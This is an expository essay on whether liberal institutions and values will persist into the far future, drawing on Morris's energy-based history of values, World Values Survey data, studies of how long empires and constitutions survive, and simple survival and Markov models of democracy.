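# Will the Far Future Keep Liberal Institutions, or Will Values and Social Arrangements Keep Changing?

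## What would it mean for the far future to resemble the present?

Liberal institutions are market economies under democratic government, with separated powers and individual rights. The combination is about two centuries old. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether it will still exist in a thousand years, or in a million. Some expect markets and elections to survive in forms we would recognise. Others expect our descendants to become at least as strange to us as we would be to Stone Age foragers. Change could also stop altogether because some group acquires the means to stop it.

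In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) divide democratic institutions into majoritarian ones, chiefly elections, and structural ones, such as the separation of powers, which splits government among bodies able to check one another. Individual rights to property and contract shape how the market works, and rights to speech and voting shape how the government answers to the public. Every advanced liberal country combines these institutions and rights differently, so Sweden and Japan can both count as liberal despite their different parties and welfare systems.

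Elections alone are not enough. About half of the world's countries are democracies, according to Our World in Data's *200 years ago, everyone lacked democratic rights* (2021). Our World in Data counts a country as a liberal democracy only if it holds free and fair multi-party elections and also gives its citizens further individual and minority rights. In 2023, only 32 of the 179 countries it covered qualified. Neither count measures markets, so both are a rough guide to how common the full combination is.

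### Values, institutions and social arrangements

The far future could resemble the present in some of its values, institutions and social arrangements but not in others. Values are what people care about, such as honour, equality, piety or comfort. Institutions are rules and the bodies that uphold them, such as elections, courts and property. Social arrangements are how people live and work, including who marries whom, who works for whom and who outranks whom.

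Institutions, values and social arrangements influence one another, but one can change greatly while the others barely change. Switzerland was already an old democracy when it first let women vote in national elections, in 1971. The reform reflected a large change in the standing of women, but the ballots, parties and parliament carried on much as before. Conversely, a coup can abolish elections in a week and leave family life and religion almost untouched. So a large change in values does not by itself show that institutions will fall, and a constitution's long survival does not prove that people still want what its drafters wanted.

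"Value change" means any change over time in what people or other agents care about, whatever its cause and whether it is good or bad. Unlike "progress" or "decay", the term doesn't imply a judgment. How far values have really changed is disputed. In an exchange in Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, someone raises this doubt with the economist Robin Hanson, who answers that values have changed on nearly every subject where people have them, including gender, family, work and religion.

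Hanson's explanation is cultural evolution, in which beliefs and practices change because some are copied, survive or spread more than others. Suppose one village stores grain for bad years and its neighbour does not. After a famine, more people are left in the first village, and the survivors in the second have a reason to imitate them. Grain storage can spread this way even if nobody understands why it works, and so can any habits of thrift or obedience that happen to go with it. Humans have been able to change much faster than other animals because they can pick up a practice within a lifetime, without waiting for genes to change. Hanson uses a separate term, cultural drift, for change in shared norms that selection no longer keeps adaptive.

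### The time scales

"The far future" covers any span from about a thousand years upward. An institution might easily last a thousand years and still have no chance of lasting a million.

According to Our World in Data, almost everyone in 1789 lived in a closed autocracy, a system in which citizens have no say over their rulers through multi-party elections. Farming is roughly ten thousand years old. Our World in Data's *The future is vast* (2022) follows demographers who count human beings from 200,000 years ago. It assumes that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, a rough midpoint between published estimates of 0.6 and 1.7 million. Humans may not follow this pattern, because they can destroy themselves with nuclear weapons but can also watch for asteroids.

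The outer limit for life on Earth comes from the sun, which brightens slowly as it ages. As the climate warms, chemical weathering of rock speeds up and draws more carbon dioxide out of the air. Eventually plants die from either too little carbon dioxide or too much heat. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, simulated this with a three-dimensional climate model and found that plant life could last up to about 1.8 billion more years, or 1.35 billion under a more conventional assumption about how little carbon dioxide plants can live on. Earlier estimates were much lower, at 100 million years in a 1982 calculation and 900 million in an influential one from 1992. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) finds that at least another billion years is likely, though large enough swings in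 volcanic activity could bring the end sooner.

Even the pessimistic 1982 estimate gives plants half a million times as long as liberal democracy has existed. If those two centuries were a single day, farming would have begun seven weeks ago, our species would have appeared less than three years ago, and plants would have almost 25,000 years left on the 2026 estimate. These estimates don't show that people will survive that long, and descendants who settled other planets would not face the same limit. But two hundred years is such a small share of the time plants may have left that a good record over that period tells us little about the far future.

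### One state, or a kind of state

A type of institution can outlast any single example of it. Hardly any bakery lasts three hundred years, but there have been bakeries for thousands of years. Similarly, republics can continue to exist after a particular republic collapses, because people elsewhere, or later, build new ones.

The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026*, an annual assessment of the world's political systems, reports that the United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over fifty years. The institute counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. This is bad news about one country and the present decade, but it is much weaker evidence about whether liberal democracy will exist in the year 4000, since a country could lose and regain it several times before then.

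For liberal institutions to last as a type, something has to keep re-creating them. Hammond (2017) argues in *The Future of Liberalism and the Politicization of Everything* that liberal principles, in their most general form, are practical tools that people have rediscovered repeatedly throughout history, not the invention of a single philosopher. If he is right, the fall of every existing liberal state would not end liberalism. If liberal democracy instead arose from a series of unusual circumstances in a few countries, such a collapse might be permanent.

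It is unclear how much a kind of institution can change before it becomes a different kind. An election that excludes women is still an election of a sort, though few people would now call the result democratic. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group concerned with the long-term effects of advanced AI, describes the American founders' values as having persisted for about 250 years in "modified but recognisable form". Recognisability is a sensible test, but it depends on who is judging, and the founders might not agree with us about the result. The boundary will be even vaguer over a million years. A forecast that liberal institutions will last should therefore name the features that have to survive. A reasonable minimum would be rulers whom the public can remove and property that people can trade.

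### Three forecasts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and digital minds come up in all of the forecasts. AGI is AI that can do almost all human work at least as well and as cheaply as people. A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, whether it is an AI or a copy of a human brain. Whoever controls the software can copy the mind and edit it, including what it wants. Human beings have never had that power over their successors. Parents and teachers can try to pass on their values only while they are alive, and they succeed only in part.

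The first forecast is that liberal institutions last in adapted form. Its best-known statement is Fukuyama's (1989) *Have we reached the end of history?*, which suggested as the Cold War was ending that Western liberal democracy might be the "final form of human government". Fukuyama thought liberalism had won primarily in the realm of ideas, so the later return of autocracy in many countries does not refute him outright. Goldstein and Salib describe how a much later version could look, with many kinds of humans and AIs living on a vast number of planets and trading with one another. Some planets govern themselves in near isolation, while wider federations share common rules that get weaker as more members join. Almost nothing on sale would be familiar, but markets and democratic institutions would still determine who gets what and who governs. These institutions might have to adapt radically,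 since someone who owned enough computers could otherwise manufacture AI voters. Whether markets and democracy would still do their job in such a world is a separate question. Goldstein and Salib offer the sketch as an illustration of what they favour, not as a prediction.

On the second forecast, values and institutions keep changing without limit. Hanson expects the large changes of the past to continue even without AI. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes a related idea, an "evolutionary future", in which competition drives the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is farming, which yielded more food per area of land than hunting and gathering. Farmers therefore grew more numerous and tended to win fights with foragers over territory, and foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker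 than foragers, and most people would probably have refused the change if they had been given the choice. Digital minds that compete for work, and that can be modified to do it better, might change in a similar way far more quickly. The two ideas differ, though, because values can also change for reasons other than competition, such as argument or fashion, and because competition could, as Assadi points out, settle into a stable pattern if technology ever stopped advancing.

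The third forecast is that change stops because something is locked in. Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the world, such as its ruling values, is very likely to persist for a very long time. The blog Cold Takes gives the examples of who holds power or which religions dominate, fixed "plausibly for billions of years". Lock-in is the extreme case of path-dependence, the lasting influence of early events on later outcomes, and there is no sharp line between the two. Forethought illustrates path-dependence with the question of whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after the arrival of AI far more capable than people. The winner's system of government might change a great deal afterwards, so nothing in it need be locked in, but the future could still differ depending on which country won.

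History so far has been in constant flux, which looks like strong evidence against any forecast of permanence but does not guarantee future flux. Forethought illustrates this with a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but still leaves the ball in one slot. The comparison does not show that history will also settle. Those who think it will rely mainly on AGI, which might preserve a set of values without ageing or forgetting. Goldstein and Salib object that the best-known version of this argument also needs a dominant institution, a single body with uncontested military and economic power over a civilisation, and that no such body has ever existed.

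Whether a society is locked in is a separate question from whether it is liberal. In one of Forethought's thought experiments, Stalin is able in the 1950s to copy his mind into software, or to train an AGI that closely imitates him. He could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, that regime might never have ended, and it would have been fully locked in without any liberal institutions. Suppose instead that the officials were just as incorruptible, but their only orders were to hold elections on time and protect speech and property. Voters could become devout, lose their faith, give up meat or stop admiring hard work, and the elections would go on. Their values could change freely, except that a majority that came to despise elections could not abolish them. A liberal order that lasted only because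 each generation chose to keep it would not have even that restriction, but it would be easier to lose.

### What will happen and what would be best

All three forecasts are claims about what will happen, which is a separate question from which future would be best. Someone may think liberal institutions are the best humanity has found and still expect them to be gone in five hundred years, or may expect them to last and regret it.

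The literature does not always clearly separate predictions about the far future from judgments about what would be good. Assadi does so explicitly, saying that almost nobody would have chosen an evolutionary future but that it could still turn out to be worth choosing. Goldstein and Salib use the slogan "liberalism forever" to recommend markets and democracy as the best way to run the far future, and their view would remain coherent if a dictator took over the world tomorrow. They also distinguish the best institutions from the best outcomes. They hold that one can judge which rules are more likely to lead somewhere good without first settling the dispute over whether a good future consists of pleasure, virtue or something no one has yet thought of.

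Forecasts and recommendations require different evidence. Knowing how long past regimes lasted and why they fell helps predict what will happen. It cannot show that a regime deserved to last, which takes moral argument and some account of how people fare under the alternatives. Still, forecasts and recommendations affect each other. Recommending that an institution be made permanent is pointless if nothing can be made permanent, and people who are convinced that an institution is worth keeping will work to keep it, which makes it more likely to survive.

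## How much have values and social arrangements changed so far?

Most people in the ten thousand years before the nineteenth century thought it right that kings ruled subjects and husbands ruled wives, but most people today say they favour democracy and equality between the sexes. The archaeologist Ian Morris, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), tries to explain that reversal and an earlier one that came with farming. He covers about twenty thousand years and sorts societies by how they get their energy. Foragers gather and hunt wild plants and animals, farmers live mainly off domesticated plants and animals, and modern societies add coal, gas and oil.

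The table gives the typical attitudes in each kind of society. They are averages, and many real societies depart from them.

| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political rank | Hostile to it; would-be chiefs face mockery or exile | Rank is natural, often with a godlike king at the top | Hostile in principle; everyone has the same legal rights |
| Wealth | People should share, and own little | Large gaps are right and proper | Some inequality is useful, but the state should limit it |
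| Men and women | Men usually lead, but marriage and sex are fairly free | Men rule, and wives and daughters must be chaste | Equality is right, though practice lags behind |
| Violence | Acceptable in some feuds and raids | Wrong between neighbours, right for rulers | Almost always wrong |

According to the think tank IEET's summary of *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, the Gini coefficient for wealth, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything, averages about 0.25 among foragers and 0.48 among farmers. A review of the book on the forum LessWrong gives very rough estimates that perhaps 10% of foragers were killed by other people, compared with 5% of people in farming societies and 0.7% of people today. At the 10% rate, a forager band of a dozen would have about one killing every 25 years, so an anthropologist who stayed for two years would probably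 not see any.

Peasants seem to have sincerely believed in rank. Morris calls their outlook the Old Deal. It held that some people have a duty to command and others to obey, and that life goes well if everyone does their part. Even rebels mostly accepted it. According to the LessWrong review, they usually wanted to replace a bad king with a good one, and hardly ever wanted to abolish kingship.

The evidence for all this is thin. Archaeologists can find wounds and grave goods but cannot observe what people thought. Modern foragers may differ from their predecessors because they have met farmers and governments and live on land that farmers did not want. Few peasants could write, and much of what scholars know about their values comes from anthropologists who visited villages in the twentieth century. Relations between the sexes among foragers are especially open to dispute. In a 2022 interview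 with Wiblin and Harris (80,000 Hours podcast, *#134*), Morris calls foragers very egalitarian, even about gender. The Cold Takes post *Hunter-gatherer gender relations seem bad* interprets a table of 33 forager societies, scored on 13 properties such as whether women can be leaders, as evidence of male domination.

### Morris's claim and his critics

Morris argues that a society's source of energy ultimately explains its values. When people capture more energy, their numbers grow and they live closer together. They need new ways to organise themselves, and different societies try different ones. Cultural evolution favours the societies whose values suit the new conditions. A farming people could have gone on despising kings, but on this account it would probably have lost out to neighbours who obeyed one. Morris told Wiblin and Harris that energy changes the advantages and drawbacks of people's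 choices but does not determine what kind of society they have, and that people usually choose without knowing what will work.

If Morris is right, liberal values are in some danger. He expects people to abandon the values they now hold dearest once those values stop being useful, which he thinks will happen fairly soon.

The same book prints replies from four critics. The classicist Richard Seaford objects that classical Athens was both a farming society and a democracy, and is too important to treat as a minor exception. Jonathan Spence, a historian of China, finds Morris's account bland, with no sense of what it was like to live in any of these societies. Pitetti (2017) agrees with both in a review of the book, *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*. Morris replies that all scholarship simplifies, and that the only issue is how much simplification a problem calls for. That is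 fair, but it does not answer the objection about Athens. Athenian democracy excluded women and slaves, so it was still far from modern values, but it shows that people with the same source of energy could disagree about something as basic as who should rule.

The novelist Margaret Atwood asks about horse-riding herders, who are missing from the three types, and Ranalli (2016) makes the same point in *Fueling Value Change*. Herders prized toughness, loyalty and honour, and they became the ruling class in farming societies from Egypt to China, so lords and peasants in one country could hold quite different values. Ranalli also thinks that a society's organisation matters more than its fuel, because merchant cities such as Venice had much in common with modern societies long before coal. On that view, a world running on nuclear or solar power could keep roughly today's values.

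The philosopher Christine Korsgaard makes a different kind of objection. She distinguishes the values people hold from the values they ought to hold, and suggests that the farming age distorted people's grasp of the values they ought to hold. Her objection concerns whether the last two centuries count as moral progress or merely as adaptation, not the record of what changed.

### A partial return to forager life

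Robin Hanson uses the same contrast between foragers and farmers, but he thinks rich societies have partly returned to the older way of life. Wei's *Liberals versus conservatives?* quotes a 2010 post in which Hanson argues that people behaved like farmers when farming required it, and that richer people feel free to follow habits that come more naturally. The main exceptions are schools and workplaces, where ranking and obedience help produce the wealth. In Lantz's paraphrase, we are extreme farmers at work and foragers at home. An office worker may take orders all day and get a yearly rating from a manager, then go home to a partner chosen for love and children who answer back.

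Hanson's later post *Staying Like Foragers* extends the comparison to world politics. A forager band would gossip about a problem until it reached a consensus that everyone then went along with. Hanson sees a similar process in how elites around the world now settle on shared policies.

Hanson's idea fits the record on rank and sex fairly well. It fits violence badly, since foragers tolerated more of it than farmers did and modern people tolerate less than either. It doesn't fit wealth very well, because modern voters accept fortunes that a forager band would have forced the owner to share. But if he is even partly right, some recent change has been a return to older ways. That kind of change could slow down once people have gone back as far as they like, and it could reverse if they became poor again.

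### Slavery, marriage and religious authority

Broad types hide the pace of change, which is easier to see by following particular arrangements through time.

The record of change is clearest for slavery. The laws of Hammurabi, from Babylon in about 1750 BC, prescribed death for anyone who sheltered a runaway slave. Aristotle defended slavery in the fourth century BC, though he knew that some people thought it contrary to nature. Slavery was more common in some places than in others, and Ranalli denies that farming societies needed it. It also did not decline steadily. Slaves made up about a tenth of the people recorded in England in 1086, and slavery had nearly vanished there by about 1200, but British ships later carried some three million Africans across the Atlantic.

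Slavery had been lawful for at least 3,500 years, but it lost its legal standing almost everywhere within about two hundred. Vermont banned adult slavery in 1777. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, restored it in 1802 and abolished it again in 1848. Parliament passed an act in 1833 to end it in most of the British Empire, and the United States followed in 1865, Brazil in 1888, Saudi Arabia in 1962 and Mauritania in 1981. Many people still illegally force others to work. Opinion also changed, and Morris told Wiblin and Harris that by the end of the nineteenth century anyone who defended slavery was starting to look like a crackpot. Historians still argue about why these changes happened.

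Marriage has changed less evenly. Anthropologists often report that most societies have considered it ideal for a man to have several wives, though most men in them had only one. Discover's *Farmers, foragers, and us* adds that people who hold this ideal are now a minority of humanity. The medieval Catholic Church forbade marriage even between distant cousins until 1215, when it narrowed the ban to third cousins and closer. English wives gained control of their own earnings in 1870 and of their other property in 1882. Japan abolished the legal powers of the household head in 1947, China banned concubinage and forced marriage in 1950, and Tunisia banned polygamy in 1956. In 2001 the Netherlands became the first country to let same-sex couples marry.

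Ireland shows how fast marriage norms can change. In 1995 its voters approved divorce by a margin of less than one percentage point. Twenty years later 62% voted for same-sex marriage. Yet a man may still legally take several wives in much of Africa and the Middle East, and marriage between cousins remains common in Pakistan. Changes in marriage have not spread as widely as the ban on slavery, which is nearly universal.

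The political power of religion has both risen and fallen. The emperor Theodosius made one form of Christianity the official religion of the Roman Empire in 380. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg let German princes choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their territories, but subjects who disagreed had only the right to leave. The authorities in Edinburgh hanged a student for blasphemy as late as 1697. The United States barred Congress from establishing a religion in 1791, France separated church and state in 1905, and Turkey abolished the caliphate in 1924. The Catholic Church accepted a right to religious freedom in 1965. But in 1979 a revolution put clerics in charge of Iran, a modern state with plenty of oil. Several other countries in the Middle East have grown rich without becoming less religious, which counts against the view that strict religion is a leftover from farming societies.

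### What surveys have measured since 1981

For recent decades, we can use surveys to study values instead of inferring them from laws. Interviewers for the World Values Survey asked people about family, religion, politics and morality in seven rounds between 1981 and 2022. In the 76 countries that have taken part at least twice, 406,185 people have answered. Interviewers question a new representative sample of each country's adults in each round, rather than following the same individuals.

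Forty questions about values appeared in all seven rounds. To see whether countries are becoming more alike, one can put the answers on a common scale from 0 to 1, average them for each country and measure how widely the averages spread. Countries grew further apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The greatest divergence was over whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion can be justified, and whether children should learn obedience. Between the first round and the last, the spread between countries (the standard deviation of their averages) grew by these amounts:

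| Question | Growth in the spread |
|---|---|
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | 141% |
| Is prostitution justifiable? | 94% |
| Is euthanasia justifiable? | 61% |
| Is obedience important in children? | 42% |

The first round covered far fewer countries than the last, so the wider spread could simply reflect a more varied set of countries. But the divergence also appears among 33 countries with data from the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s. Those countries differed more in the 2000s than in the 1990s, with no clear further rise in the 2010s. The overall trend is small, at about 0.004 per round on a scale from 0 to 1 when averaged over all forty questions, and most of the divergence is in a handful of questions about personal freedom.

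Countries' values can grow apart while moving in the same direction. Between 2000 and 2020, the average rating of homosexuality as justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them widened by half. Income does not explain this, since output per person had risen from about $25,000 to $50,000 in both places. On other questions, countries moved in opposite directions. Between the first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

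In general, support for personal freedom rose in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and stayed fairly level in Asia and Africa. Richer countries had more unusual values than poorer ones in Europe, but not in Asia or Africa. Neighbouring countries became more alike. Citizens came to agree more with each other in some countries and less in others. In the United States, election surveys show that groups of like-minded citizens moved further apart between 2008 and 2020.

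This is poor evidence that trade, wealth and contact will bring every country to the values of the liberal West. It is not strong evidence against that idea either, because forty years is a short time for such a process and some countries may simply be following later. The forty questions also provide little direct evidence about support for liberal institutions.

### Did the deepest values change?

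A sceptic can accept everything above and still deny that the most basic human values have changed much. In one of the conversations that Lantz paraphrases, the AI researcher Katja Grace suggests to Hanson that the values that serve as means change a lot, while core ones, such as wanting to be happy, hardly change. Hanson replies that people in the ancient world cared much less about happiness than we do.

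The evidence for constancy is better in how people treat one another. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for moral judgments of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Pacific islands of Chuuk, where people could admire open theft as a show of dominance.

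That much agreement rules out the idea that human morality can be just anything, but it leaves a great deal open. The seven kinds of behaviour often conflict, and societies can approve of all of them while ranking them very differently. For example, the list includes both deference to superiors and fair division. Morris's farmers gave much more weight to deference than his foragers did, and a society could move from one pattern to the other without ever judging either behaviour bad. The list also leaves open who is entitled to this treatment. A Roman could return every favour, respect his neighbour's property and divide an inheritance fairly while owning fifty people. When abolitionists won, millions of people gained a claim to fairness, which was already an accepted value.

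The same history can show large or small changes in values, depending on how abstractly one describes them. Danaher, in *Axiological Futurism*, a paper on how to study future values, notes that people can stay committed to justice while changing their minds about whether it requires progressive taxation, for example. Family duties are another example. Marrying the person your father chose was once a serious duty in many places, but few people in Sweden now defend it. The more general duty to consider your parents' wishes has weakened, and the duty to be good to your family has hardly changed.

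Hanson doubts that there is any principled place to stop. In Lantz's paraphrase of his music example, someone might not mind losing a favourite song as long as people still liked hip hop, or losing hip hop as long as they still liked music. They might even give up music for some other skilled and expressive art. Each step makes it easier to say that the value has survived, but gives up something people enjoyed. Grace answers that whatever a person values is worth preserving, but this does not help much if people cannot say whether they value the song, the genre or something broader.

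The most abstract values are of little use in forecasting the future of liberal institutions, because they could last another million years without elections. Ranalli expects security and autonomy to remain core values whatever form society takes, and he may well be right. But by his own account, peasants gave up autonomy in exchange for a lord's protection, which was one way of acting on those values. People also loved their children and returned favours under the pharaohs.

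## How long do institutions and values usually last?

States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all the early ones are gone. Researchers therefore have enough complete lifespans to use survival analysis, which estimates how the risk of ending changes with age. A person's risk of dying doubles roughly every six or seven years. Institutions seem to follow different patterns, and forecasts about the far future depend heavily on which pattern holds.

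### States and empires

*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) found that 41 empires between 3000 BC and AD 600 lasted 220 years on average. Their lifespans fit an exponential distribution, as would be expected if an empire's risk of collapse in any given year did not depend on its age. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) found the same pattern in 168 empires, which lasted 298 years on average.

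The fit is least certain for the longest-lived empires, which matter most here. With a constant risk and Ciliberti's average lifespan, about six of the 168 empires would be expected to last more than a thousand years, and five did. The chance of any reaching two thousand years would be less than one in five, but two are listed at about that age: the Pandyan dynasty of southern India and Elam in what is now Iran. They may be real exceptions, or historians may have counted several states as one.

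Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found instead that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. They studied 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and found a similar pattern in a separate database of 291 polities. They suggest that environmental damage, growing inequality or rulers who take too much from their subjects could weaken a state over that time. Some modern countries may follow another pattern. *Cliophysics*, an analysis of how long political systems last, describes a risk that starts high, falls, and then rises as a regime loses legitimacy.

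Arbesman disagrees with Scheffer's team about a state's first two hundred years, but they agree that the risk it faces is roughly constant after that. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that liberal institutions, at about two hundred years old, have already survived their most dangerous period.

All these figures depend on what counts as an ending. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, which describes the database behind the 324 states, Kemp (2024) warns that an "end" can be anything from the collapse of a whole society to a coup that replaced one dynasty with another. Kemp also left out 30 polities whose dates or status as states were too doubtful, including Elam, the Papal States and the Venetian Empire, which were all long-lived. Arbesman's data, reprinted in Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, give Rome 400 years and Byzantium 350, while Ciliberti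 counts them as one empire that lasted more than a thousand years.

How long Chinese monarchy lasted depends on whether one counts reigns, dynasties or the office of emperor. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg's *Here today, gone tomorrow* found that half of the emperors' reigns between 221 BC and 1911 ended within ten years, with no sign that the risk of a reign ending changed as it went on. Dynasties lasted up to about 300 years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). The office of emperor lasted more than two thousand years.

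### Constitutions

Written constitutions last a much shorter time. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton traced 792 constitutions that independent states adopted between 1789 and 2006. They estimate that half last no more than 18 years and that only 19% last 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), gives a median lifespan of 19 years. Countries were most likely to replace a constitution when it was about 10 or about 35 years old, and the risk seemed to fall only as it approached 50. Even much older constitutions are sometimes replaced, as Sweden's was in 1974 after 165 years.

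The most common threat to a constitution, in their account, is a president or prime minister who wants more power than it allows. Getúlio Vargas could not stand for re-election under Brazil's 1934 constitution, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. Later presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia faced similar limits, but their constitutions survived because they could persuade legislators to amend the text. Across the whole sample, a constitution that was fairly easy to amend had a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for one that was fairly hard to amend.

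A constitution's lifespan is also a poor measure of how long a type of government lasts. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions after 1844 and remained authoritarian through nearly all of them. After Chile became a democracy, it kept the constitution that the dictator Augusto Pinochet had commissioned, with large amendments. About half of all constitutional replacements occurred with no change of regime within three years. The short lives of constitutions are therefore weaker evidence that liberal institutions will not last than they first appear, and a constitution's long life is weak evidence that they will.

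### Institutions that lasted more than a thousand years

Taagepera, who compiled the dates Arbesman used, notes that few states have lasted a thousand years. Some other institutions have, but they changed a great deal over that time.

The bishop of Rome still leads the Catholic Church, and its members still recite a creed from the fourth century. But the early bishops of Rome had far less authority over other bishops than a modern pope has. Cardinals took over the election of popes only in 1059. Popes also ruled a large part of Italy for over a thousand years, until the Italian army took Rome in 1870. Priests in most countries said Mass in Latin until the 1960s.

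Japan's imperial house has supplied emperors from one family since at least the sixth century. The family, the title and much of the ritual lasted, but the emperor's powers changed. For most of the period between 1192 and 1868, military rulers called shoguns held the real power. The 1889 constitution made the emperor sovereign, and the 1946 constitution, adopted under American occupation, made him a symbol with no power over government. The dynasty may have survived partly because ambitious men could rule through the emperor and had little to gain by replacing him.

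Chinese governments chose officials by written examination from about 605 to 1905. The basic idea of competitive tests on classical texts survived the fall of several dynasties and conquest by the Mongols, who suspended the examinations for decades, and by the Manchus, who kept them. In the early centuries only a minority of officials got their posts this way, and most of the rest came from powerful families. Later the examinations became the main route to high office, and the state prescribed one school's interpretation of Confucius. The government itself finally abolished the system because officials had come to think the country needed modern schools.

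We cannot estimate from these three cases how likely an institution is to last, because people pick them out for having lasted. Nobody keeps a list of the priesthoods and royal houses that started at the same time and disappeared. The cases do show that an institution can keep its name and ceremonies while losing its function. Romans went on appointing consuls for more than five hundred years after Augustus had taken away the consuls' power. Elections could survive in the same way, with voters choosing people who decide nothing. Such a society would fail the minimum test of a liberal order, which is that the public can remove its rulers.

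### Working out the odds

If an institution's risk of ending is constant and the mean life is 220 years, its chance of lasting another *s* years is e^(−s/220), regardless of its age. Its chance of lasting another thousand years is about 1%.

A more hopeful rule estimates how much longer an institution will last from its current age. If we observe it at a random moment in its life, there is a 50% chance that we are in the first half, and so a 50% chance that it will last at least as long again. More generally, an institution of age *t* has a t/(t + s) chance of lasting at least *s* more years. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott popularized this reasoning in 1993. It gives a 200-year-old institution a 17% chance (200/1,200) of lasting another thousand years.

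| Assumption, for an institution aged 200 | 1,000 more years | 10,000 more years | 1,000,000 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk, mean life 220 years | 1.1% | Under 1 in a billion billion | Effectively zero |
| Constant risk, mean life 298 years | 3.5% | About 3 in a million billion | Effectively zero |
| Chance of t/(t + s) | 17% | 2% | 1 in 5,000 |

The two rules give almost the same chance of failure next year, 0.45% under a constant risk with a mean life of 220 years and about 0.5% under Gott's rule. They differ more over longer periods because under Gott's rule the yearly risk falls as an institution ages, to about 0.08% by the age of 1,200. Almost the whole gap in the table comes from this assumption about risk at ages that liberal institutions have not reached.

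The data on states suggest a constant risk of ending at high ages, while the data on constitutions weakly suggest a falling one. Kemp also mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties whose lifespans followed a power law, which makes very long lives much more common than they would be under a constant risk. These samples are too small to settle what happens after a thousand years.

The average risk of failure among surviving institutions can also fall over time even if no institution gets safer. Suppose, for illustration, that 99 of every 100 institutions have a mean life of 200 years and one has a mean life of 100,000, each with a constant risk of failure. After 1,000 years, most of the ordinary ones have failed, and a survivor has about a 60% chance of being the durable kind. But at 200 years, about 36 of the 99 ordinary ones survive, so a survivor has less than a 3% chance of being durable.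 A sample of 41 institutions would include no durable one about two times in three. Someone who believes that liberal institutions are unusually durable could therefore be right even if the record of past empires doesn't support the belief, but they would need a reason other than the age of those institutions.

For an institution to have a 50% chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk of failure must be about 7 in 10 million, some 6,500 times lower than the risk for Arbesman's empires. Two centuries without a failure could not show that the risk is nearly that low, since an institution with a 1.5% yearly risk would still have about a one in twenty chance of surviving that long. An estimate that low would have to come from an argument about causes, for example that AGI would remove the usual reasons institutions fail.

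### When new examples replace the old

A kind of institution is more likely to last than any single example of it, because people can create new examples as old ones fail. Suppose each year a share *a* of autocracies become democracies and a share *b* of democracies become autocracies. If *D* is the democratic share of countries, the two flows balance when a(1 − D) = bD, so the long-run democratic share is a/(a + b).

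Suppose, hypothetically, that 2% of autocracies become democracies each year and 1% of democracies fail. The average democracy would then last a hundred years, and very few would last a thousand without a break, but in the long run two-thirds of countries would be democratic at any one time. If the failure rate rose to 4%, that share would settle at one-third. If autocracies stopped becoming democracies, democracy would eventually disappear, even if democracies rarely failed.

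*Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (Klimm, 2022) estimates a more detailed model of this kind from the records of 193 countries between 1800 and 2018. The model has 21 grades, from full autocracy to full democracy, and a country's chance of moving to another grade depends only on its present one. In the model's long run, 46% of countries are full democracies, 28% are autocracies and the rest fall in between. A full democracy takes 337 years on average to become an autocracy, while a full autocracy takes 84 years to become at least partly democratic. Full democracy is therefore the most durable type in the model, but it never becomes universal, contrary to what some of Fukuyama's readers expected.

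Klimm acknowledges that the model treats countries as independent, even though regimes often fall in waves, as they did in Europe in the 1930s and again when the Soviet Union collapsed. Klimm also notes that the estimates are probably too favourable to democracy, because the two centuries in the data were unusually good for it. A more serious problem for the far future is that Klimm gave every possible change of regime at least a small probability, including changes that no country had ever made. That is a reasonable way to handle sparse data, but it guarantees that neither democracy nor autocracy can vanish for good in the model, so the model cannot help us judge whether one of them will.

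The number of separate countries also matters. In the invented example, a world of two hundred independent states would almost always contain many democracies. A single world state with the same yearly risks would be democratic two-thirds of the time, but each time it stopped being democratic, the world would have no democracy for about fifty years on average. Nobody would then have a working example to copy, which might make a return to democracy less likely than the formula assumes.

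### Values that persist for centuries

Values have no founding date, so researchers usually look for old differences between places that are still visible today. Voigtländer and Voth (2012) compared German towns where residents massacred Jews during the Black Death, around 1349, with towns where they did not. Nearly six hundred years later, people in the towns with medieval massacres were more likely to attack Jews in the 1920s and to vote for the Nazi Party. The link was weaker in towns with a lot of trade or immigration. If the link is real, parents must have passed on the hostility without much direct contact with Jews, because many of the towns had no Jewish residents for centuries in between.

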